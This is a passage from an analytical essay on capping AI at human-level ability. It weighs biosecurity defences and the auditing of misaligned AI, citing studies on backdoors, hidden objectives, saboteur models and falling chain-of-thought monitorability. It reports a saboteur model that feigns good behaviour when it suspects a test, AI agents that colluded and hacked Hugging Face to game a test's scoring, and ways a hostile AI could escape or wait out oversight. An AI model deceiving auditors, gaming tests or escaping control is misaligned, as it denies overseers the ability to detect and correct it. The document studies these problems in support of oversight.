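AI can weaken this check by helping people design proteins that behave like a known one but look different to the software. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, used AI design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins. Some of the leading screening tools missed a large share of them. The team told the tools' developers and the authorities before going public, and developers repaired their software. Afterwards the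 tools caught on average 97 percent of the versions that seemed most likely to keep their function. Nobody made the altered proteins, so it remains unclear how many would have worked.

The repair took about as much skill as the redesign. The people who made it used AI tools that potential attackers could also get, and were ahead because they looked for the weakness first and kept quiet until the repair was ready, much as software researchers do. As with software, the repair protects only the companies that install it.

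Companies that do not screen at all are a bigger gap. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, was still arguing for mandatory screening in June 2026, according to *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter. The newsletter adds that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed an open letter in support. (An AI model drafted most of that news item, with light editing by the newsletter's author.)

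Human-level AI could examine every doubtful order as carefully as a good biologist and ask the customer sensible questions about it. That would make strict screening cheaper, because companies now need scarce experts to sort out false alarms. A superhuman system might predict what a protein does even if it resembles nothing in nature, and a strict ceiling would deny defenders that ability. The ceiling would also limit attackers' design tools, but only if it covers narrow biological models, which need little computing power. Companies could still decline to screen their orders wherever the law allows it.

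### Vaccines and drugs

A system that could have designed Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine instantly would have saved about three of the 343 days between the publication of the virus's genome and the vaccine's authorization in the United States. Scientists published the genome around 10 January 2020, and Moderna and its government partners settled the vaccine's design by 13 January. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and the United States authorized the vaccine on 18 December.

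The comparison slightly understates the value of intelligence, because those three days depended on years of earlier research on related coronaviruses. The virus also turned out to be fairly easy to vaccinate against. Four decades of work have not produced a vaccine against HIV, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many viruses have no cure. For a pathogen like that, a superhuman designer might succeed where every expert has failed, and no amount of manufacturing capacity would help without a design.

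Testing took up most of the 343 days. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 volunteers in the main trial of their vaccine, and the final analysis had to wait until 170 of them had caught Covid-19. Volunteers received two doses three weeks apart, and the main analysis counted only illnesses that began at least a week after the second dose. Immunity therefore took four weeks to build up in each person, regardless of the designers' ability. An outbreak that doubles every three days can double nine times in four weeks.

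After authorization, factories still had to make the doses and health workers had to give them. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorizations, only about half of the world's population had received a full course.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to have a vaccine ready for authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of recognizing a new threat. Human-level AI could help by designing many candidates at once, planning trials, checking the data as they arrive and drafting regulatory documents. It would help even more before the outbreak. CEPI counts about 25 families of viruses that infect people. During a plateau of several years, researchers with plenty of AI help could develop a prototype vaccine for each family and test its safety in volunteers. They would probably fail with some families, but for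 the others they would only need to adapt the prototype when a new outbreak began.

Superhuman AI might shorten vaccine testing by predicting how a vaccine behaves in the body accurately enough that a small trial would be sufficient. But regulators would first want to see many correct predictions, and they could only confirm each one with a trial. The benefit would therefore arrive slowly, perhaps over the same years in which human-level AI could prepare prototype vaccines.

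OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan that includes giving vetted biodefense teams access to the company's models, states that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing and clinical systems. OpenAI acknowledges these limits even though it sells models to biologists and has good reason to emphasize what AI can do for them. The plan does not estimate how much time AI would save.

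Drugs can sometimes arrive sooner, because doctors can try ones already approved for other diseases. Human-level AI could search for candidates within hours. Doctors would still have to test whether the drugs work in patients, and a drug that helps the sick does not necessarily stop them from infecting others.

### Protection that needs no knowledge of the pathogen

Some defenses work before anyone has identified the pathogen. A filter catches particles because of their size and motion, so it works equally well against known and unknown viruses. An N95 respirator, the disposable mask common in hospitals, stops at least 95 percent of the particles that are hardest to catch. Leaks around the edges matter more than the material, and US workplace rules assume that a properly fitted respirator cuts the wearer's exposure tenfold.

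How much this matters for an outbreak depends on how many people each patient infects. Suppose again that infections double every three days and that each patient infects others about five days after catching the disease. Each then infects about 3.2 other people (2^(5/3)). Cutting transmission lowers that number, and the effect on growth is much larger than the cut itself.

| Cut in transmission | Doubling time | Days gained by tenfold sensitivity | Growth over 100 days |
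|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 days | 10 | 11 billionfold (impossible in practice) |
| 50 percent | 7.5 days | 25 | 10,000-fold |
| 60 percent | 14.5 days | 48 | 120-fold |
| 70 percent | None | Not applicable | The outbreak shrinks |

These figures are a simplified illustration, but they show why the defenses depend on one another. Without physical protection, the vaccine in the earlier example comes too late no matter when officials detect the outbreak. If masks and cleaner air halve transmission from the day of detection, an outbreak detected at 100 infections reaches about a million by day 100, and one detected at 1,000 reaches about ten million. Earlier detection then prevents about nine million infections, and most of the population is still uninfected when the vaccine arrives on day 100.

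Respirators could cut transmission by more than half. Suppose they block 90 percent of the virus in both directions and each person wears one in half of all contacts. Transmission then falls to about 30 percent of its former level ((1 − 0.5 × 0.9)² ≈ 0.30), just enough to make the outbreak shrink. But people take masks off to eat and sleep, and families infect each other at home. Masks also do nothing against diseases that spread through food, water or insects.

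Cleaner air protects people who won't wear a mask. In a room with steady ventilation, doubling the supply of clean air roughly halves the amount of airborne virus, whether the air comes from outside or through a filter. A newer method uses lamps that shine far-ultraviolet light, at about 222 nanometers, into occupied rooms, where it inactivates airborne microbes but barely penetrates skin or eyes. Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested five such lamps in a room-sized chamber and found that they reduced airborne bacteria by 98.4 percent, equivalent to replacing the air an additional 184 times an hour. The lamps also produce some ozone. Researchers have less evidence on how many infections they prevent in ordinary buildings, and little data on people who spend years under them.

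AI of any level adds less here than in the other fields. Human-level copies could design cheaper masks and lamps or work out which buildings to refit first, and a superhuman system might find better materials. But good masks and filters already exist, and people still need to buy and install them. At an assumed price of $30 each, reusable respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. Refitting buildings would take longer. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so at half a million a year the work would take about twelve years. That is longer than the halt in Plan A, though governments could start before the halt begins.

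### Whether biology favors attack

Pilz and colleagues suspect that attackers have the advantage in biotechnology, and Hendrycks and colleagues make a fuller argument for this view. They argue that cures take a long time to develop, and a self-replicating pathogen does its damage before they are ready. They compare the problem to missile defense, on which the United States spent heavily during the Cold War without becoming able to stop a full nuclear attack. Neither work estimates the size of the attacker's advantage.

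Both are persuasive about defenses that people develop in response to a new pathogen, but they apply much less to respirators and clean air, which can be in place before the attack. The comparison with missiles is also imperfect. A single warhead that gets through destroys its target, but a mask that stops most of the virus can still help end an outbreak, because an outbreak shrinks once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average.

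Physical limits slow attackers too. Hendrycks and colleagues use Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, to show what a small group can do, and they expect AI to make such groups far more dangerous. But when the cult released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo two years earlier, nobody fell ill, even though the cult had money, laboratories and members with scientific training.

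The best evidence on whether AI removes this obstacle comes from a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

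With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but plausible values ranged from 0.7, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6. The result rules out a dramatic benefit for novices from those models, but little else.

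Models have improved since, but by October 2026 nobody seemed to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer ones. Written tests suggest that the gap in knowledge has closed. SecureBio reports that leading models now outscore every human expert it has tested, even in the expert's own field. Human-level AI would also be better than the trial's models at spotting mistakes and explaining how to correct them, so the trial probably understates what attackers could do with AI held at human level.

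People with written advice still have to learn by doing. *Five Things* describes research by Antonia Juelich of Cambridge, who interviewed 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. Members used chatbots to plan attacks and got around the safeguards with little trouble. One said the group used AI advice to learn to jump trenches on motorcycles. Eight succeeded, and eighteen died practicing. As far as Juelich could tell, the group was probably not pursuing biological weapons.

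Robots could take over some of the manual work. The same newsletter, again in its AI-drafted part, mentions ProtoPilot, which turns written laboratory instructions into steps for a robot and succeeded in 88 percent of its physical tests. If such machines spread, attackers would need less practice. Defenders would also get vaccine candidates and test results sooner, but robots cannot make volunteers' immune systems respond faster.

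The more lasting asymmetry is in timing. An attacker can fail for years in private before anything begins to spread. If the defender starts work after the release, infections keep doubling during every delay. Better AI on both sides does not change this, since both still have slow physical work to do. Defenders can avoid the problem only by stocking masks, refitting buildings, testing prototype vaccines and setting up surveillance before an attack.

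A ceiling would therefore harm biological defense less than the attacker's advantage might suggest. Defenders would go without better assessment of unknown sequences, better screening of newly designed proteins and perhaps vaccines that no expert could devise, but attackers would go without superhuman help in designing a pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues fear diseases that evade detection and resist treatment, and the more such a design exceeds what experts could achieve, the more the ceiling protects against it. Attackers may well lose more than defenders, because better design would remove only part of a defender's delay but could make a pathogen much harder to stop. This is an inference, and it fails if the ceiling does not hold for small specialized models.

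An expert-level pathogen could still kill millions, and even a small yearly chance of one adds up over a long plateau. Kokotajlo's fear that a single terrorist might be impossible to stop remains reasonable for a country that has made no preparations. Defenders are weakest today in preparation, for reasons that have little to do with AI. For example, SecureBio's laboratory can process more than 80 samples a week, but before its new grant it processed far fewer because it could not afford the consumables.

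## Detecting misaligned AI with inspectors of equal ability

The developer of a misaligned AI has the whole system on its own computers before the system does any harm, whereas health officials first see a new pathogen when it turns up in patients or sewage. The developer can test the AI, look inside it and retrain it. An alignment audit systematically searches a model's behavior, training or internal workings for signs of misalignment. However, the system may hide its aims, and may be at least as able as whoever examines it.

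### How a ceiling helps the inspector

While AI keeps improving, the newest system may surpass every inspector that people have reason to trust. Developers could try to close the gap in steps, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight. It works only if every step does, and if each of ten steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, all ten succeed about 60 percent of the time. If AI is held at human level, the next model is no more capable than the last, so a trusted inspector doesn't become obsolete.

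A ceiling at human level should also let human experts check the AI inspectors, though this is an inference. By definition, the best human experts are as capable as a single copy of the suspect, and they are not themselves misaligned AIs. They are too few and too slow to read everything that millions of copies produce, but they can check samples of an AI inspector's work and recognize false reports. If an inspector lies in 1 percent of its reports, experts who recheck 300 of them at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one lie.

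Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* makes the fullest case for catching misalignment at about this level. It proposes half a dozen largely independent tests. Developers would try to provoke misbehavior, examine the model's internal workings and keep watching it after release. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. No single test would be reliable, but a misaligned system would have to evade them all. It would have to tell real opportunities to misbehave from staged ones, and keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and its internal representations. Anthropic considers this close to impossible for a system that is not substantially superhuman. It expects the strategy to start failing once systems reason about AI safety much better than people do, because they might find ways around the tests that no human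 would think of.

The essay assumes that companies will pass through the human-expert range quickly and will need something that works in the meantime. It does not propose a ceiling, but a ceiling would keep AI in the range where the argument applies.

### What happens as the ability gap closes

Engels and colleagues measured the effect of the gap by having language models play four games against one another. In each game a Guard tries to catch or stop an opponent called Houdini. Each model received one score for playing Guard and another for playing Houdini, on the Elo scale that chess players use. The Guard's chance of winning is then

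p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G is the Guard's score and E_H is Houdini's. As a measure of general ability, Engels and colleagues took each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if Houdini were 400 points ahead in general ability and the Guard's side could use intermediate models as steps.

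| Game | What the Guard does | Success at a 400-point gap | Who gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Finds the secret killer among the players | 13.5% | Guard |
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | Spots a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% | Houdini |
| Wargames | Stops an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% | Guard |

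A judge who flips a coin wins half of all debates, so even the best of these results amounts to almost no oversight. The percentages are also extrapolations, because they assume a gap of 400 points, while the tested models' Chatbot Arena scores spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377.

Oversight generally succeeds more often as the gap in ability shrinks, which supports the case for a ceiling. But two models of equal general ability have even odds only if that ability helps as much with hiding as with finding. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the Guard's score rises faster with general ability than Houdini's, so the Guard does better against an equal as both become more capable. In Backdoor Code, the Guard starts ahead but Houdini gains ground, and at high enough levels an equally able Houdini would win more often than not. How safe it is to hold both sides at equal ability can therefore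 depend on the level, so a regulator would want to know which kind of game real oversight resembles before setting the ceiling.

The Backdoor Code result is less alarming than it looks. To win, Houdini had to write a working backdoor and get it past the Guard. More capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard. At a human-level ceiling, nearly every model could write a working backdoor, so Houdini would have little left to gain from writing more backdoors that work. However, the programs were short and a person would often have noticed the tricks, while a real backdoor could be spread over many files. The researchers also told the models to play Houdini, and a system that acquired hidden aims in training might behave quite differently.

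### Access, repetition and numbers

An inspector that is only as capable as the suspect still has an advantage, because it can read the suspect's training data and internal workings, while the suspect sees only what the inspector shows it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested how much this access helps. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the automatic graders that developers use in training, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not see its internal workings or training data, did not. One team's failure is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what happened when AI ran the investigation.

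In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that succeeded at the same task 13 percent of the time. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were essential to its successes. It tended to fix on an early idea and stop looking for others. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Four independent attempts at 13 percent each would include at least one success 43 percent of the time, so the larger group did only about as well as four independent agents. Here too, copies of one model seem to miss the same things, although the comparison is a little unfair because the combining agent also had to recognize the right answer.

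Plan A would give outsiders some of this access. The public research that helps attackers build a model would also help inspectors examine one, especially since companies would have to reveal the values they try to instill in their models.

Inspectors can also repeat a test as often as they like, because they can return a model to exactly the same state, with no memory of the first attempt, and ask the question in a different way. But when developers keep retraining until a model passes, they also select for misaligned models that the tests cannot catch, a problem Anthropic acknowledges in *Putting up Bumpers*. Suppose half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, and the tests catch 90 percent of misaligned models and never flag a good one. Of the models that eventually pass, about 9 percent are misaligned. If 90 percent of attempts produce a misaligned model, that share rises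 to 47 percent.

So the same tests can be nearly adequate or nearly useless, depending on how often training goes wrong, which nobody knows. Anthropic thinks a developer with an excellent set of tests might repeat the cycle thousands of times and still be able to rely on them, but that two or three tests could become unreliable after a handful of rounds. A plateau would involve many rounds, because companies barred from making their models more capable would still train new ones to be cheaper or faster, and somebody would have to audit each one.

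### How well automated audits work

The best evidence on a wide range of hidden behaviors comes from *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring one country. They also trained the models not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each audit, it questioned the model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

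The auditor guessed correctly in 35.5 percent of attempts when it used only ordinary conversation. Its success rate rose to 58.0 percent with the most useful tool, which had a second model write many varied fragments of text, outside the usual chat format, for the suspect model to continue. Most of the improvement came from models that had learned their behavior by reading documents about it, where the auditor succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. The improvement largely disappeared for models that had learned from examples and then gone through the stricter training against confession.

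Access to a model's internal workings helped the auditor less than in the earlier experiments. On the easiest group of models, tools that gave this access raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. One technique, which pushes a model's internal state toward honesty, made the auditor worse on every group and cut its overall success to 22.3 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up the right clue without helping the auditor. Sometimes the auditor hardly used the tool, and sometimes it could not pick out the clue from the noise or work out what the clue meant. A more capable auditor might well do better at these tasks, which is an argument for superhuman inspectors.

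The figures do not transfer directly to a contest between equals. Haiku 4.5 is newer and generally stronger than Llama 3.3, and it still missed most of the behaviors when it could only talk. It also had an advantage because every model it investigated was hiding something. But it is a small, cheap model, and it had to finish each investigation within 25,000 tokens. A human-level auditor with an adequate token limit could do far more, but so could a human-level suspect.

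*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to what developers do before a release. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. A human researcher who didn't know which model was which then had two hours with the results and identified all five correctly. Only one of the three saboteurs stood out in the automated auditor's own reports and scores.

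The auditor had found the evidence against the other two. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage, but it lost track of the incriminating notes when it summarized thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder faults. Fixing that takes better record-keeping more than greater intelligence. But the experiment is a minimum test, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide the sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues expect models that merely do slightly worse work than they could to be much harder to catch, since each lapse looks like an honest mistake.

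### Rare failures, staged tests and shared blind spots

An audit covers only the situations its designers think of. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 100,000 realistic situations. An audit with 2,100 conversations has about a 2 percent chance of including one of them, while an audit with a million conversations is almost certain to. Human-level copies could run a million conversations cheaply. Running that many can make up for much of the limited coverage, provided the model behaves in a test as it would in real use.

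Running more tests may not expose a misaligned AI. In one conversation published by Treutlein and colleagues, a supposed employee pressed an AI saboteur to release another AI model without permission. The saboteur considered whether the request was a test, and noted that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom to do damage later. It then refused, as a well-behaved model would. Only its private reasoning revealed its intentions, so it would have passed any number of further tests of that kind that judged only its behavior.

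Inspectors can also share a weakness with one another or with the suspect. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as monitors that had to decide whether to block an action. The clue was a value of the wrong kind for its field. The models fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of the best possible score, which a 20-line program could reach. When a sentence was added telling them what to compare, the models scored at least 99.7 percent. Before the hint, more capable models did no better than weaker ones, though nine models are too few to rule out a modest difference. Without the hint, running more copies of any of these monitors would have achieved little, and so, apparently, would switching to a more capable one.

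The inspector itself may be untrustworthy. One of the harmless models in the Anthropic experiment wrote a clearly false and misleading report when tested as a monitor. If developers build an inspector from the same base model and by the same methods as the system it examines, a fault in the training could affect both.

### Reading what a model does not say

An inspector who could read a model's thoughts directly would have less reason to worry about staged tests. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, describes a tool called the Jacobian lens that does a limited version of this. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment. The Jacobian lens estimates which words the numbers in a middle layer make the model more likely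 to output, now or later, even if it never outputs them.

It does so by measuring how a small change in the middle layer would affect the last one. If h_ℓ,t stands for the numbers at layer ℓ and position t in the text, the researchers calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over all later positions t′ (and t itself) in a thousand sample texts. Multiplying the model's current numbers by J_ℓ, and then applying the step that normally turns the last layer into words, produces a ranked list of words. The averaging removes whatever is peculiar to one text and leaves the model's general readiness to mention an idea.

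The researchers tried the lens on two models they had trained to misbehave. In one, which catered to the biases of its automatic graders, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". In the other, which was prone to writing malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". During some alignment tests of other models, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared, a sign that the model had recognized the situation as staged. When the researchers suppressed those representations, some models showed malicious tendencies that were otherwise hidden. Suppressing them is the most promising answer so far to the problem of models recognizing tests, because it lets an inspector check whether a model's good behavior depends on that recognition.

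The inspector doesn't need to be smarter than the suspect for any of this. The lens is a calculation and has no expertise, so even a strict ceiling on AI ability would presumably allow it, and human-level copies could read its output around the clock. There is also some evidence that models cannot fully control what the lens picks up. When researchers told a model not to think about something and it failed, the word "damn" appeared in the lens's output.

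The lens has serious limits. Apart from some experimental extensions, it handles only ideas that fit into a single word or word fragment, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The researchers call it approximate and incomplete. They knew what they had trained into the two misbehaving models, which made "secretly" easy to interpret. In ordinary use, the same word might come up because the input was a spy novel.

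### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, is an easier source of evidence for developers. Its value depends on monitorability, the extent to which the reasoning contains the information needed to notice misbehavior. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability had declined in its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is better at controlling what it writes there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the technical documentation as calling the decrease "substantial".

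*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI ran these tests both with and without encouraging the model to avoid its monitors. The decline also appeared without encouragement, so encouragement does not explain all of it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in innocent-looking text.

OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Much of that drop is probably real improvement, since the monitors see a model's actions as well as its reasoning. But if Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitors will also miss more misbehavior, and the flag count alone can't show how much of the drop is due to each. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

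A ceiling on AI ability would halt this decline only if rising ability caused it. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before the model writes anything, leaving room for more unwritten reasoning. Several safety experts told Fortune (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, 2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They expect other companies to copy the design and extend it until people can't follow a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

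The design is efficient, and companies under a ceiling on ability would still compete on cost and speed. They might keep making reasoning less readable throughout the plateau without breaking any rule about ability. This would also weaken the plan in *Putting up Bumpers*, which relies on future models doing little more unwritten reasoning than models did when it was written. A government that wanted inspectors of equal ability to succeed would need a separate rule on readability.

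### Whether a superhuman inspector would be better

A superhuman inspector might understand internal workings that no expert can interpret, or devise a test that nobody else has thought of. In the earlier example, where nine in ten training attempts go wrong, if the inspector caught 99 percent of misaligned models instead of 90 percent, the share of misaligned models among those that pass would fall from 47 percent to about 8 percent.

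But weaker inspectors would first have to establish that the superhuman inspector was honest, and their unreliability was the reason for wanting a stronger one. If they could verify a general superhuman system, much of the reason for the ceiling would already be gone. If they got it wrong, the result would be worse than having no inspector, since a misaligned one could approve other misaligned systems and developers would believe it. A human-level inspector could also be misaligned, but experts can still recheck its work. Developers therefore lose less by forgoing a superhuman inspector than one might infer from the percentages, at least until alignment researchers can show which superhuman systems to trust.

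### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented detection of a misbehaving AI outside a planned experiment came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably been responsible, and it then moved to contain them.

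METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. According to early accounts, they were after the answers.

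Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI, the developer, even though it had only the traces and speed of the intrusion to go on, while OpenAI could examine the agents themselves. Finding 70,000 messages between agents that were not supposed to be in contact did not require superhuman insight. A few copies of a human-level AI could have read them all in an afternoon if someone had assigned them to it.

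*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes oversight capacity, which is what an organization could understand and control with its expertise, staff and tools, from the oversight it actually achieves. Achieved oversight can fall short of capacity because of cost or negligence, and the July incident looks like such a shortfall. After it, OpenAI began to monitor the complete records of its internal use of Astra and similar models. It now also monitors all external use in which Astra operates other software, which takes significant computing power.

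This failure was easy to detect, though, because hundreds of agents attacked a company that was bound to notice. The hidden failures that worry Kokotajlo would have no victim to report them, so the incident provides little evidence about how long one could last.

### Containing a hostile system

Developers who find a hostile system on their own machines can switch it off, which takes authority but no special intelligence. Containment is harder if copies have escaped, or if the system already runs factories, banks or government offices that depend on it.

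otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, consider whether defensive AI could defeat a hostile system in that situation. (They wrote the post partly with AI.) Their main concern is that a defensive AI must obey the law and a hostile one need not. A hostile system can spread to any server it manages to hack and hire people with stolen money. A security company's AI may have little right to act outside its clients' servers, and an AI working for the police has to stay within its own country. Sending one abroad without permission might look like an act of war. If a hostile system's owner supports it or doubts that it is dangerous, defenders may have no legal way to stop it until it commits a crime.

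Defenders also have advantages, including legal sources of money, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Hardware may be the most important. Human-level AI will probably need specialized chips to run at a useful speed, and according to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers. An escaped system would have to hide in those data centers or make do with the remaining 1 percent. Governments could avoid much of the legal delay by agreeing beforehand on who may order a data center to shut down a customer, and how quickly. None of this would stop an undeclared system above the ceiling, because its owners would already have chips that inspectors missed.

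Even a badly outnumbered system could do great harm in one field. otto.barten and Martin recommend several imperfect layers of defense, but warn that the layers fail together if victory in a single field is enough for a takeover. A hostile human-level system that obtained a dangerous pathogen would not also need to win on the internet. Defenders would then depend on the same masks, air filters and early detection that protect against human terrorists.

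Seth Herd, who commented on the post, thinks defenses like these work against AI of roughly human ability but not against a superintelligence that can invent truly new strategies. He calls them a stopgap that gives months to years of extra safety. By that reasoning, they would keep working for as long as AI was held at human level.

A ceiling might also make a hostile system more patient. otto.barten and Martin suggest that an AI facing replacement within months might attempt a takeover with poor odds, which would at least give people a warning. If new models brought no new abilities, companies might keep old ones in service for years, and a hostile system could wait while businesses and governments came to depend on it.

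If the hostile system were a popular product, many of the AIs that defenders would normally use would be copies of it. Defenders would then need a model from another developer, and Plan A's market of equivalent products should offer plenty. But the plan also makes all training methods public, so rival companies may have copied the method that caused the misalignment.

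## Exempting defensive systems and giving defenders early access

Under a ceiling, defenders would most miss superhuman tools that could tell from a few genetic fragments whether an unknown virus is dangerous, spot gaps in a software specification, or make sense of a network that nobody has documented. A government might keep the ceiling but let defenders use tools like these, or it might give them human-level AI before the public gets it. Both ideas are difficult because most defensive tools also help attackers.

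### Narrow superhuman tools

Aguirre's plan allows narrow tools without a special exemption, because it forbids only systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues in *Engineering the future*, part of Keep the Future Human, that people would lose surprisingly little under these rules. Programs that recognize speech, play games or make scientific predictions already outperform people, and they need far less computation than his limits allow. He also wants a national program in which AI tools rewrite existing software so that people can verify its security.

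*Compute accounting technical details*, an appendix to the essay *Keep the Future Human*, gives example limits of 10^27 operations for training a system and 10^20 operations per second for running it, or about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at full speed. According to Pilz and colleagues, AlphaFold took about 10^20 operations in total to train, so the training limit is ten million times higher. The appendix also sorts systems into risk tiers and lists AlphaFold as strong in intelligence but not in generality. A developer could train a system that is strong in only one of the three qualities (autonomy, generality and intelligence) without approval. Before its release, national authorities might still want to approve a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable.

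These rules would leave tools like AlphaFold legal for both defenders and attackers, and much lower limits would hardly change that. The MIRI treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate that those chips need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so they could match AlphaFold's training compute in under two hours. A developer would also need good biological data and a laboratory to test the predictions. A limit low enough to stop small biological tools would also stop a great deal of ordinary research.

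A regulator could instead judge each tool by what an attacker could do with it. The judgments in this table are inferences, and specialists might dispute some of them.

| Superhuman tool | Use to a defender | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak detector | Recognizes an engineered pathogen sooner | Shows whether a pathogen would escape notice |
| Protein function predictor | Helps to screen DNA orders and design vaccines | Helps to choose harmful designs |
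| Software flaw finder | Finds flaws to repair | Finds flaws to exploit |
| Proof writer for software | Proves that a program meets its specification | Very little |
| Reader of a model's internal workings | Reveals hidden aims | Helps to train a model that passes inspection |

The proof writer is the easiest to exempt. The outbreak detector and the reader of internal workings would help attackers mainly by letting them test one design after another, so these systems are also good candidates if their owners keep them on their own servers and limit who can use them. The flaw finder is a poor candidate because attackers and defenders want the same answer from it.

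A superhuman flaw finder may not be narrow. Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious flaws for Anthropic's partners, is a general model. If a program understood code better than any expert, it could probably also improve the code that trains AI. A company might try to get around the rule by building a forbidden general system and training a small specialist on its outputs. Aguirre would prevent this by counting the larger model's training toward the smaller one's total.

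He also suggests joining limited components, both AI and ordinary software, into larger systems that people can follow and control. This complicates a strict ceiling, because a human-level AI that can consult AlphaFold and a superhuman outbreak detector might do better at biology than any expert ever has. If inspectors test the AI together with its tools, it breaks the rule, and human-level AI could not use the tools that the government exempted. If they test it alone, it passes, but so would an attacker's AI with the same tools. The best human experts use AlphaFold too, so a reasonable compromise might be to compare the AI with experts who have the same tools.

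The MIRI treaty bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Narrow tools are far less capable than that. The treaty encourages research on applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. For larger projects, the treaty's technical body may grant exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. These exceptions can allow training above 10^24 operations, which is usually banned.

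An AI that designs vaccines would probably count as medical technology, and one that detects misaligned AI might qualify under safety evaluations. But software security is not among the examples, and the director would find it hard to call an AI safe if it were superhuman at finding software flaws. The United States and China could each veto an exception, and both would have inspectors at any large training run. An American agency that wanted a better AI for finding flaws would therefore need China's consent, and would probably have to let Chinese inspectors examine its code and data. The inspections would reassure China, but they would also show a potential attacker how the defense works.

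### A license to exceed the ceiling

A bolder exemption would let a few licensed general systems exceed the ceiling, but only for defense. The MIRI exceptions come closest to this, although Scher and colleagues did not design them for that purpose. For example, a government could keep one superhuman system in a guarded data center with no internet connection. Vetted staff would give it defensive tasks, and only finished results, such as software repairs and vaccine designs, would leave the building.

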